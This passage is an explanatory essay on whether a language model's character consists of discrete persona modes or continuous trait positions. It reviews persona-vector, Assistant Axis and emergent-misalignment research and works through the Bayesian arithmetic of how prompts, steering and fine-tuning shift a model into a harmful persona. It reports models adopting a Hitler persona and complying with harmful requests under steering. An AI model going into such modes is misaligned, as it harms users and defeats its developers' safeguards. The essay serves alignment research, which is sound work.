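# Alignment implications of discrete versus continuous structure in model character

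## What does it mean for a model's character to be one of several modes, or a point in a space of traits?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. One network can write as a doctor, a pirate or a bored teenager, but the chatbots that companies build from such networks nearly always answer as a patient, well-informed helper. There are two ways to describe how training produces this helper. Training may pick out one of several distinct characters and make it far more probable than the rest. Or the model may have a single adjustable character, which training moves along continuous scales such as honesty, warmth and aggression. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, use both descriptions, sometimes switching between them in the same text without saying so.

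### From base model to Assistant

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, an algorithm runs the network over a huge body of books, news articles, code and forum threads. It adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the network gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the text. A network that has only been through pre-training is called a base model.

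Predicting human writing well requires some model of the people involved. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story completed by the base model behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David writes a lukewarm reference. A network can only assign that ending a high probability if it represents what David wants and what Linda does not know. The same is true of predicting a politician's speeches or an argument on a forum, so a base model becomes able to write as very many different characters.

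Many writers call every member of this cast a persona. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reserves the word for a stable and recognisable profile of beliefs, values and traits that a model can express on different occasions. This stricter sense is the useful one here, because the question is whether such profiles are separate things.

A base model can already serve as a crude chatbot if its input is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", because the network continues the Assistant's lines. An early method put fourteen sample conversations before the request to set the tone. Post-training is all the training that comes after next-token prediction on the large corpus and aims to shape the model into an assistant. Developers adjust the parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less probable. The Assistant is the persona that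 post-training makes the default in conversations with users.

Much of the base model remains after post-training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model didn't write a poem but continued the line as if it were a fragment of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. But post-training also changes some of what the model writes outside the Assistant's turns. In another test, a user's message offered the model an agreeable task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, and broke off before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in heads 88% of the time and tails 1%, even though it was completing the user's words. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability.

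### Activations and directions

To find a character inside the network, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a token. Each layer produces a list of these, several thousand long in a mid-sized model, and a list of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, usually think that particular directions in this space correspond to particular features of the text. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is a feature's direction, with length one, the dot product *h · v* measures how strongly that feature is present.

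Character traits also have directions in a model's activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a list of 240 traits, including *speculative*, *dramatic* and *acerbic*. For each trait, a language model wrote pairs of instructions, one calling for the trait and one discouraging it. The paper collected thousands of answers under these instructions, scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, and averaged the activations over the answers. The trait direction, which many papers call a persona vector, is the average with the trait minus the average without it. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs (activation steering) strengthens or weakens the trait.

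*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions can be extracted early in pre-training, before the Assistant exists, and still steer the post-trained model. The paper takes this to support the view that post-training elicits personas instead of installing them, and adds that post-training "only tunes its volume". Eliciting a persona suggests selecting one of many, while tuning a volume suggests moving along a continuous scale. The experiment favours neither picture, since a model could reuse a direction from pre-training whether or not its characters are separate.

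### The persona selection model

The best-developed account of what post-training does, published by Marks and colleagues in February 2026, also describes character in both ways. They do not claim that its ideas are original. Informally, the account is that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many personas, post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant, and the Assistant's traits then largely explain how the chatbot behaves.

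The forum edition of *The persona selection model* states the idea formally in terms of probabilities. Pre-training gives the network a distribution over personas, and with it a set of hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example pairs an input *x* with a desired output *y*. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y* gain weight, and those that predict a different answer lose weight. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears. The account also explains why a model that researchers trained to use archaic bird names then answered that the United States has 38 states, because the training examples were evidence that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century.

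"Elicit" suggests that training called up a persona that already existed, while "refine" suggests that training changed one. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, is closer to the second reading. It describes post-training as fleshing out the Assistant and establishing that it is especially knowledgeable and helpful, while staying roughly within the space of existing personas. The formal statement is closer to selection, but it refers to a distribution over personas without specifying whether that distribution is a few separate clusters or a continuum. The distinction between changing a persona and selecting one came up when a reader, commenting under *The persona selection model*, tried to use the account for prediction. The reader contrasted it with a published forecast in which heavy further training distorts the existing persona rather than switching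 to a new one.

Post-training must do more than select a persona learned in pre-training. Marks and colleagues point out that no persona in the pre-training text knows the syntax Anthropic's models use to call software tools, so post-training must add this knowledge to the Assistant. They also consider the stricter view that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) only reweights hypotheses, and find it somewhat too strong for the evidence. Some internal features exist only in post-trained models, though in one study these were less than 1% of the total.

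### The two pictures

On the mixture picture, a model holds several distinct personas with different weights, and training and prompts change the weights. Each of these personas is a mode. If *w*ₖ(*x*) is the weight of mode *k* in context *x*, and *p*ₖ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that this mode would reply with *y*, the model's output follows

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*x*) · *p*ₖ(*y* | *x*).

Training on the pair (*x*, *y*) updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each character's weight by *p*ₖ(*y* | *x*) and then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one. In the pure form of the picture, training changes only these weights and not the characters themselves.

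On the trait-space picture, character is a position on continuous trait scales, and training and prompts move that position. If *z* is the list of trait values, the output *y* for an input *x* follows *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), and training replaces *z* by *z* + Δ for some shift Δ. Every intermediate character is possible, and each small shift produces a slightly different one. *Persona cartography* trained small add-on sets of weights for the "Big Five" personality traits in models from three families, then amplified, suppressed and combined the traits by scaling the add-ons, reversing their sign and summing them. In *Thousand-dimensional structure*, Africa and Irving (2026) hope to find a space of perhaps a thousand dimensions that describes how a model's behaviours hang together, and a point in it that would still describe an aligned system when that system is far more capable than people. The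 same essay also uses the picture of discrete modes when it summarises the persona selection model as a Bayesian update that selects an Assistant persona.

The two formulas are special cases of a more general one. *R²A* (2026), a paper on making models hold an assigned persona, builds on the persona selection model and writes behaviour as an integral over a persona state *z*:

π(*τ* | *x*, *p*) = ∫ *q*(*z* | *x*, *p*) · *P*(*τ* | *x*, *z*) d*z*.

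Here *p* is a description of the wanted persona, *q* gives the probability of each state *z* in the context *x*, and *P* gives the probability of the text *τ* once the state is fixed. If *q* is concentrated on a few separate values of *z*, the integral becomes the weighted sum of the mixture picture. If *q* is one narrow peak that training moves, the result is the trait-space picture. The two pictures therefore differ in the shape of *q*, and a broad *q* with several peaks would lie between them.

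### Basins

The philosophers Beckmann and Butlin describe such a middle case. To investigate which parts of a language model, if any, could count as a mind, they group the interpretability findings under three hypotheses of increasing strength.

Their first hypothesis is that trait directions act as gateways, meaning that a single direction shapes behaviour in most or all contexts. Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. They add that steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and hardly at all in late ones, as one would expect if the direction guides what later layers do.

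The second hypothesis is that the directions together form a persona space with few dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin draw on *The Assistant Axis*, a study in which three models played 275 roles and researchers recorded the average activations for each role. Four dimensions captured 70% of the variation among roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main dimension, the Assistant Axis, measures how far the model is acting as the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin call this evidence promising but limited because it comes from one study of fairly small models.

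Both hypotheses could hold in a perfectly smooth space. The third introduces discreteness by claiming that persona space contains basins, regions that correspond to coherent personas and have natural boundaries between them. Beckmann and Butlin give two tests for a basin. It must be privileged, meaning that the model tends to enter it, and sticky, meaning that the model resists leaving it. For the basin to count as a persona, the gateway property must also hold inside it, so that being in the region affects conduct across unrelated subjects. Moving within a basin is then something like a change of mood, while moving to another basin is a change of character. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for an Assistant basin, an "evil" basin, and a third in which the model describes itself as conscious.

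*On the functional self of LLMs*, an essay on how models come to have beliefs about themselves, also uses the word, describing post-trained models as falling into "consistent persona basins". But one basin is not enough for a mixture. If the space had one deep basin and were smooth everywhere else, the Assistant would return after small pushes and would have no second character to turn into. The middle picture approaches the mixture picture only when there are several basins with ridges between them, so that a pushed model either returns to its basin or moves all the way into another.

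Some voices a model can put on have no basin of their own. Beckmann and Butlin call these roles: shallow profiles that sit on top of a persona. They say a model can play Charles Darwin, but there is no Darwin persona. The example comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), by Sturgeon, Africa and Black. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true, and set the scale so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After fine-tuning on 300 question-and-answer pairs per historical figure, Llama 3.3 70B gave in-character answers to 98% of questions about its identity. Yet the scores of falsehoods the figures would have believed, such as that an "aether" carries light, rose by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the same model, the scores of falsehoods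 about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. That is a large difference in depth, although the probe may pick up something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Role-play also had some effect, because the model marked down falsehoods that suited the character less than it marked down other falsehoods on the same topics.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result by a different method in *Many Are My Names*. They told a small model, Gemma 3 4B, that it was a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, and broke its activations down into thousands of separate features. At a middle layer, after filtering, the Assistant shared 44 features with these role-play characters but only 7 with the characters in stories that the model wrote. The role-play characters kept a core of Assistant features and added others, so it would be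 a mistake to count them as modes on a level with the Assistant.

### Where the discreteness could lie

Evidence of separate modes may concern three different things, and a result about one need not carry over to the others.

Character can be discrete or continuous in its distribution across whole conversations. If a researcher started the same model ten thousand times and recorded the character that appeared in each run, the records might fall into separate groups or spread evenly around an average. In the mixture picture, the weights are the share of runs in each group. If the weight of a harmful mode climbs slowly from 1% to 20%, the rate of harmful answers rises smoothly, as it could if a single character shifted gradually, so an average over the runs hides the weights.

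The question also applies to a model's activations within one conversation, which may stay inside one region, move gradually between regions or jump. Danilov and colleagues found an internal state that accompanies immersed storytelling and role-play, and which the Assistant sometimes enters when a user expresses strong emotion. Gemma entered it at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. The transition into what looks like the same state can evidently be abrupt in one network and gradual in another.

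Visible behaviour is the easiest to measure. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) treats each persona's answers to a questionnaire as one point and computes the distances between neighbouring points to compare a population of simulated people with a human one. However, clusters of answers are weak evidence of clusters inside the network. A model either gives the instructions for a weapon or refuses, so its behaviour will change abruptly when a continuously varying trait crosses a threshold. Models that behave similarly may also have changed by different amounts internally. Sturgeon and colleagues tested a more thorough method of character training, after which Llama defended its character's false beliefs under challenge 62% of the time. The emergently misaligned model defended its falsehoods at a similar rate, 56%, but the probe had registered a shift of only 0.12 in the character-trained model,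 compared with 0.28 in the misaligned one.

### Deleting a mode and lowering its weight

If there are several modes, post-training might remove the unwanted ones or only make them rare. In Beckmann and Butlin's reading of the persona selection model, post-training makes the other personas rarer by shifting weight towards the Assistant, but does not eliminate them.

A prompt can bring back a mode that has very low weight. Suppose a malicious mode starts a conversation with one millionth of the Assistant's weight, and each passage of the prompt is ten times as probable under the malicious mode as under the Assistant. Each passage then multiplies the ratio of the malicious mode's weight to the Assistant's by ten, so the two are equal after six passages. Ordinary testing would probably miss the malicious mode, because a mode that rare has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten thousand random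 conversations. If a mode's weight is exactly zero, no prompt can raise it, and only training that recreates the mode can bring it back.

Deletion could also remove useful knowledge, because a model that could not represent malicious people would be poor at spotting fraud or writing a convincing villain. In the discussion under *The persona selection model*, one participant expected that a model with no grasp of how unhelpful or dishonest people act would be pretty useless, but noted that knowing about such people differs from being able to speak as them easily. Safe deletion would have to remove the ability to speak as them easily while keeping the knowledge of how they act.

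If a model's character is a point in a space of traits, there is no separate harmful mode to delete. Training can move the model away from a harmful region, and perhaps make it harder to return, but the region remains part of the space. Africa and Irving worry about a different failure, in which developers correct the thousand dimensions they can measure and push the bad behaviour into dimensions they can't.

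Developers can test a model in only a fraction of the situations it will be used in. If its character is one of several modes, and harmful modes remain at low probability, some input could switch the model fully into one of them. Pressure could also move a character that is a point in a space of traits a long way, in steps too small to notice. A safeguard designed for one of these dangers may miss the other.

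## What would each picture predict, and can an experiment tell them apart?

Suppose a model reads more and more text that suits a harmful character. Each new passage changes the probability of the harmful mode if the model has separate modes, or shifts the model's character a little if it has a single adjustable one. A small calculation shows how much the outcomes of these two processes differ, and where they look the same.

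### How evidence changes the odds

Take the weighted sum of the mixture picture with only two modes, the Assistant (weight *w*ₐ) and a harmful mode (weight *w*ₕ), and let the context grow by one piece *e*, such as a sentence or a sample answer. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of *e* under that mode and rescales both by the same factor. Dividing one new weight by the other cancels that factor and leaves

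*w*ₕ′ / *w*ₐ′ = (*w*ₕ / *w*ₐ) × (*p*ₕ(*e*) / *p*ₐ(*e*)).

The odds of the harmful mode are *w*ₕ / *w*ₐ. Each piece multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the piece is under the harmful mode than under the Assistant. Pieces with the same ratio therefore each raise the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) by the same amount, so the log-odds rise in a straight line. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so it follows an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid.

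If the harmful mode starts with a weight of 0.001 (odds of 1 to 999) and each piece is three times as likely under it, five pieces multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, to about 1 to 4. The last column of the table shows a trait score that starts at zero and rises by 0.01 per piece.

| Pieces of context | Probability of the harmful mode | Trait score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
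| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

After three pieces, the columns agree to two decimal places. A tester who extrapolated from there would predict a probability of about 0.09 for a harmful mode after ten pieces, but the actual probability is 0.98. The calculation assumes that every piece adds new evidence. Ten versions of the same sentence would provide less evidence, so a real prompt might need more pieces.

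### Four signs of separate modes

If a model's character consists of separate modes, its behaviour should show two peaks across samples, its traits should change together, those changes should be hard to reverse, and intermediate blends should not last.

To look for two peaks, a researcher could stop the example between six and seven pieces, where the modes are equally probable, then start many conversations from that context and ask ten questions in each. If one mode lasts for the whole conversation, about half the conversations will contain ten harmful answers and the other half none. If a single character instead gives a harmful answer half the time, independently for each question, only about 1 conversation in 512 will contain all ten or none. Both cases average five harmful answers per conversation, so the average can't distinguish them. An average also hid a split in an experiment by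 Sturgeon and colleagues, who put 32 biographical facts about a historical figure into the context of Llama 3.3 70B. Over fifteen figures, the model took on the identity about 50% of the time, but the rate was 80–100% for the more famous figures and zero for the more obscure ones. That split is between different figures, though, and evidence for modes would have to come from repeated runs with the same figure.

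Traits that change together also leave a trace in the statistics. If two modes differ by *d*₁ on one trait and *d*₂ on another, and the traits are unrelated within each mode, the covariance of the two traits across conversations is

*w*(1 − *w*) · *d*₁ · *d*₂,

where *w* is the weight of the harmful mode. The factor *w*(1 − *w*) is 0.001 at the start of the example, reaches 0.25 when the modes are equally probable, and shrinks again as the harmful mode takes over. When a single character moves along its scales, the average scores change, but nothing in the picture makes the covariance rise and fall.

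Psychologists use a family of tests called taxometric analysis to decide whether a condition is a category or a matter of degree. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed its use for autism, ADHD and language disorders. *Minimization of Childhood Maltreatment Is Common and Consequential* used it to test whether people who play down childhood abuse form distinct types or differ by degree. One procedure ranks people on one measure, moves a cutoff along the ranking, and compares the average of a second measure above and below each cutoff. A difference that peaks in the middle suggests two groups. The software then simulates data with and without categories and shows which produces a curve of differences closer to the real one. Researchers could run the same tests on a language model by treating each conversation as a person and each trait score as a measure.

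The plain mixture produces only a weak form of resistance to reversal. After ten pieces of evidence, the odds of the harmful mode are about 59 to 1. Two pieces that are three times likelier under the Assistant reduce the odds to 6.6 to 1, but the probability only falls from 0.98 to 0.87. The trait score would already have gone a fifth of the way back, from 0.10 to 0.08. Ten such pieces would still return the mixture exactly to where it began. A basin would produce a stronger form of resistance, in which the way back takes more evidence than the way in. Telling the two apart requires measuring how much evidence the shift takes in each direction.

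If character is discrete, a blend of modes should not last, because a model's own writing becomes part of its context. If a model with two equally probable modes happens to write a harmful passage, that passage is evidence for the harmful mode. When each such passage is three times as likely under the harmful mode, five of them bring the odds to 243 to 1. If character is continuous, a model can stay at an intermediate point, but it may not, because a single character that imitates its own earlier tone would also drift to one side.

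*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) applies a strict test for such regions. In its experiments, a program repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as input. The paper counts a region as an attractor only if it meets four conditions: runs remain there late in the loop; they return or linger more than chance would explain; the region appears whichever software converts the texts to numbers; and runs contract towards it, re-enter it or collapse into it. The paper also inserts text into some runs, pairs each with an undisturbed run, and estimates how much inserted text makes half the disturbed runs end up in a different cluster. These are clusters of texts rather than of characters, but the same controls would suit a study of persona basins.

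### An experiment with persona questionnaires

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) reports the most thorough test of the sigmoid prediction. It treats a prompt as evidence about which persona is speaking, and activation steering as a change in that persona's prior probability.

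Bigelow and colleagues used five questionnaires, for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each contains 1,000 statements, and the model has to answer Yes or No to whether it would say each one. The persona would answer Yes to half the statements and No to the rest, so a model can't match it by agreeing with everything. Before the test question, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 0 and 128 questions with the persona's answers filled in, formatted as an earlier conversation. They then measured the probabilities the model assigned to Yes and No.

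At the same time, they steered the model by adding multiples of a steering vector at layer 12, where it worked best. They built the vector as a difference of two averages, like the trait directions described earlier. They combined 25 example counts with 29 steering strengths, which gave 725 conditions for each questionnaire. For each example count, they averaged the model's answers over 100 random sequences.

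Their formula for the odds of the target persona against everything else is

log-odds = *a* · *m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*).

- *m* is the steering strength, the multiple of the vector that the researchers add. A negative value pushes away from the persona.
- *a* is the change in log-odds for each unit of steering.
- *b* is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, so it is strongly negative for a persona that post-training has made rare.
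- *N* is the number of examples in the context.
- *γ* (gamma) sets how much evidence the examples carry.
- *α* (alpha) is a discount. At zero every example counts equally, and the closer it is to one, the less each further example adds.

The worked example above is a special case with no steering, *b* = −6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1/999), *γ* = 1.1 (the logarithm of 3) and *α* = 0. Raising the discount *α* to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, would increase the number of pieces of evidence the harmful mode needs to reach even odds from between six and seven to about 40. Bigelow and colleagues included the discount because earlier studies of long prompts had found that evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of examples.

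They fitted *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* for each questionnaire while holding back some of the steering strengths, and then predicted the model's answers at those strengths. Averaged over the five questionnaires, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.98. Setting the log-odds to zero also gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more probable than its alternative:

*N*\*(*m*) = [−(*a* · *m* + *b*) / *γ*]^(1/(1−*α*)).

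These predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Positive steering reduced the number of examples needed to reach the crossover, and negative steering increased it.

The results held up in other models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.98 for the answers and 0.91 for the crossover points. In Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.97 for both. The formula also fit Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), but that model took up the personas after only a few examples. The fit was looser, at 0.87, for traits that the model showed readily from the start, such as an interest in science.

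The formula has limits too. When Bigelow and colleagues steered very hard, the answers drifted towards an even split between Yes and No, regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini. The researchers suggest this may be because the model represents the persona non-linearly, because their method of building the vector failed, or because the model doesn't represent the concept.

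### How a smooth push produces an abrupt change

Each unit of steering adds the same amount to a persona's log-odds, but its effect on behaviour depends on the persona's starting probability, *p*. When the log-odds rise by a small amount, *p* rises by *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount. This factor is 0.001 when *p* is 0.001 and 0.25 when *p* is 0.50. Raising the log-odds by one unit takes a rare persona from 0.001 to 0.003, a change hardly anyone would notice, but takes an evenly balanced one from 0.50 to 0.73. A researcher who steadily increases the steering toward a rare persona will therefore see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden one.

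So a linear trait direction doesn't prove that character is continuous, since Bigelow and colleagues found one that works by changing the odds between two alternatives. A sharp transition doesn't prove that there are separate modes either. We can read the quantity on the left of their formula as *z*, the model's position on a scale of psychopathy, and let the chance of a psychopathic answer be the sigmoid of *z*. Every prediction stays the same, including the crossover points, but the model now has one character that changes smoothly. Many smooth quantities give an S-shaped curve when converted to a probability, because a probability has to stay between zero and one.

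The high correlations establish that examples and steering add up on a common scale. That scale could measure the odds of a persona or the strength of a trait, and only the spread across individual conversations can show which. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages, which hide that spread, and they note that their model suits averages better than raw data.

The study also assumes only two alternatives, the target persona and its complement, which covers every behaviour that doesn't match the target. But a model might contain the Assistant, a psychopath and a dozen milder cynics. If the psychopath is the target, the complement includes both the Assistant and the cynics. As the examples accumulate, the cynics would become more probable relative to the Assistant, and the log-odds of the psychopath against all the rest would no longer follow the simple rule. Bigelow and colleagues ran one test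 with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn a scrambled labelling of financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The fit was good (0.96), but the choice was still between two alternatives, the normal labelling and the scrambled one.

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) used the same collection of questionnaires. They point out that a statement that doesn't match the liberal persona need not match the conservative one, because the labels record whether a behaviour is present, not its position on a continuous axis. This is a reason to be careful with the complement. They fed statements from the questionnaires to Llama3-8B and identified the activation values that best distinguished each persona. Five ethical outlooks, including moral nihilism, shared about 18% of all values in the last layer, compared with 9% for four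 political outlooks. Moral nihilism, which Bigelow and colleagues treated as a clear alternative, may therefore overlap heavily with the other ethical outlooks.

Matching and non-matching statements formed well-separated groups in the late layers, but this does not establish that the model has modes. Cintas and colleagues kept only statements whose labels had a confidence of at least 0.85, and removing the doubtful cases creates a gap between two groups even when the underlying quantity is continuous. The model was also only reading the statements, and it may represent a conservative opinion clearly without having a conservative character to switch to.

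A different steering experiment fits less easily with fixed trait scales. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) studied a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. When the prompt called for an evil persona, a push along this direction raised the rated evilness of the answers from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the Assistant, the rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, however strong the push. The paper concludes that the direction amplifies whichever persona is active and has no fixed content. This is expected if the persona determines what the direction means. Part of the contrast could come from the flat lower end of a sigmoid, where a moderate push has little visible effect. However, the push did change the Assistant's behavior in other ways, as the Assistant complied with 45% of the harmful requests, compared with 95% under the evil persona.

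### Evidence from whole identities

Yes-or-no questionnaires measure one trait at a time, so they cannot show whether a whole character has changed. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace and favourite music, as questions answered in the first person. After about six facts, the model called itself Hitler half the time, and the way this rate rose with the number of facts fitted the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. At the same point, its alignment score on five unrelated questions, on topics such as gender roles and ruling the world, fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. In a follow-up with nine personas and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that the rate at which models identified as the persona crossed 50% within 3 to 10 facts. Harmless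 figures produced almost no misalignment, but with harmful ones the models expressed the figure's characteristic views at rates of up to 80%.

A whole set of traits does seem to change together here, as the mixture picture predicts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Berczi and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, so they could show that average identity and average alignment change after the same number of facts, but not that the model gave its worst opinions in the same runs in which it called itself Hitler. When they widened the test to 38 questions, alignment fell only from 91 to 74, because many answers, especially on AI and society, barely changed. Traits can also change together in a continuous space. Beckmann and Butlin note that trait directions are not at right angles to one another and that fine-tuning shifts several at once.

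The cases that failed are more informative. Fine-tuning on old bird names, former names of German cities or Israeli dishes can change a model's character, but putting up to ninety such examples in a prompt produced essentially no shift. Berczi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a coherent, well-known persona for the model to move to, since lists of cities or dishes don't suggest anyone in particular. In a simple trait space, ninety examples should have moved the model at least slightly towards some trait they imply, although they may have done so in a way the questions didn't detect.

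The change may also be mostly role-play. A reader who repeated part of the experiment found that the model often commented on the facts as if they were a puzzle about somebody's identity. The researchers replied that they had seen the same thing, and that a model prompted into a persona is largely role-playing. If so, the sigmoid describes how quickly the model guesses which part the user wants it to play, and provides little evidence about modes that could replace the Assistant.

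Berczi and colleagues also tried to reverse a persona. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled the prompt with ordinary Assistant answers. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. A deepening basin could explain this loss of reversibility, but a plain sigmoid predicts a roughly similar loss. The model identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes and 99% after five, a rise in log-odds from 0.9 to 4.6. Counter-evidence that lowers the log-odds by three would cut 71% to 11%, but 99% only to 83%. The comparison is rough because the recovery figures measure alignment and these measure identity. Neither account explains why, early in training, the first four to eight Assistant answers made the Hitler persona more likely, though perhaps their question-and-answer format resembled the training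 data.

Training in both directions gives a clearer test, and so far the results don't suggest a deep basin. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on harmful and good examples. Misalignment shot up as soon as harmful training began and fell sharply after only 40 good examples. The model then seemed to resist a second round of harmful training, but once the researchers controlled for differences in the data, they could misalign it again.

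### A map of 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis* looked for structure inside the network. Its researchers chose 275 roles, ranging from gamer to oracle, with help from another language model. For each role, each of three models answered 240 questions under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers per model. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role, separately for full and partial performances, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

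The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors differ most, then the direction of greatest remaining difference at right angles to it, and so on. The dimensions mentioned earlier are the components needed to explain 70% of the variance among roles: 4 for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. In answers from ordinary chats, the components explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects the text's content and grammar.

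In all three models, the first component runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant is close to the sober end, within 3% of the full range, but lies well inside the range on the next nine components. This pattern led to the definition of the Assistant Axis, which at each layer is the default Assistant's average activation minus the average for all fully played roles. The axis is useful for tracking drift in long conversations and for activation capping, which steers the model only when its value along the axis leaves a permitted range.

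The fact that a few components explain so much is evidence of structure, because hundreds would be necessary if every role had its own unrelated pattern of activations. It is not evidence of separate modes, because the analysis measures how widely the points spread in each direction and does not detect gaps between them. Points scattered evenly over a flat disc need only two components, and so do three tight clusters at the corners of a triangle.

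The map would also hide modes if they existed, because each point is an average over many answers. If a model answered half the questions as a ghost and half as the Assistant, its point would land midway between the two, where none of its answers lay. Sorting full from partial performances reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers also picked the roles, so a crowded part of the map may only mean that their list contained many similar characters.

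The choice of roles also affects the axes. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) mapped a different set of personas in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first component runs between refusal and frustration, the second between Chinese and Indian culture, and the third between fondness for emoji and for capital letters. The personas keep a fairly stable order along these components from layer to layer, so the components are not noise, but none of them is an Assistant Axis. *The Assistant Axis* recommends its subtraction method over the first component because that component may not relate to the Assistant in every model. The paper also says that a linear direction probably does not fully capture the Assistant, since some of the persona may be represented non-linearly or exist only in the network's weights.

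To reveal modes, a map would have to plot individual answers and include roles that lie between others. Researchers could ask a model to play a consultant with a trace of the ghost, then an even blend of the two, then a ghost with a trace of the consultant. The answers would spread across the range between the two characters if the space is continuous, but if the modes are separate they would cluster near each character, with few in between, even when the instructions asked for an even blend.

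## How easily can later training undo the Assistant's character?

Training changes the model's parameters, so it affects every later conversation, whereas a prompt affects only one. Many companies fine-tune chatbots on their own data, and some of that data is bad. The mixture picture and the trait-space picture differ on how much bad data it takes to change the Assistant and how much good data it takes to restore it.

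### Training as a change of weights

Suppose the network keeps a score ℓₖ (a logit) for each mode and converts the scores into weights by

*w*ₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

Fine-tuning on an input *x* and answer *y* raises the logarithm of *p*, the weighted sum Σₖ *w*ₖ *p*ₖ(*y* | *x*), by moving each logit along its gradient. A small increase in ℓₖ changes *w*ₖ by *w*ₖ(1 − *w*ₖ) times that increase, and every other weight *w*ⱼ by −*w*ⱼ*w*ₖ times it. Together these changes alter *p* by *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *p*), and dividing by *p* gives the gradient of the logarithm:

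∂ log *p* / ∂ℓₖ = *w*ₖ*p*ₖ / *p* − *w*ₖ = *r*ₖ − *w*ₖ.

Here *r*ₖ is the posterior probability of mode *k*, the probability that this mode wrote the answer once we have seen it. The push on a mode is its posterior minus its current weight. With two modes, the push on the harmful one looks like this:

| Weight of the harmful mode | Push from an answer 3 times likelier under it | Push from an answer 1,000 times likelier under it |
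|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

If the training answers are only three times likelier under the harmful mode than under the Assistant, the harmful mode grows slowly while it is rare and then quickly. Training pushes on a rare mode roughly in proportion to its weight, so a mode that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as many training examples before it starts growing quickly. In a prompt, where each example adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the rarer mode would need only about two more examples. But the slow start disappears if the Assistant would almost never write the training answers. A long answer can easily be 1,000 times likelier under the harmful mode, because the likelihood ratios of its successive words multiply.

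The same arithmetic explains how a few contrary examples could reverse the change. When the harmful mode has a weight of 0.99, one answer that is 1,000 times more likely under the Assistant than under the harmful mode lowers that weight to about 0.09. The Assistant never disappeared, so good data only has to increase its weight. By the same argument, a harmful mode that good data has made rare could return just as fast.

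A real network might not store its weights as a list of logits. The optimisers developers use also often enlarge small gradients, which would shorten the slow phase.

### Training as a movement along traits

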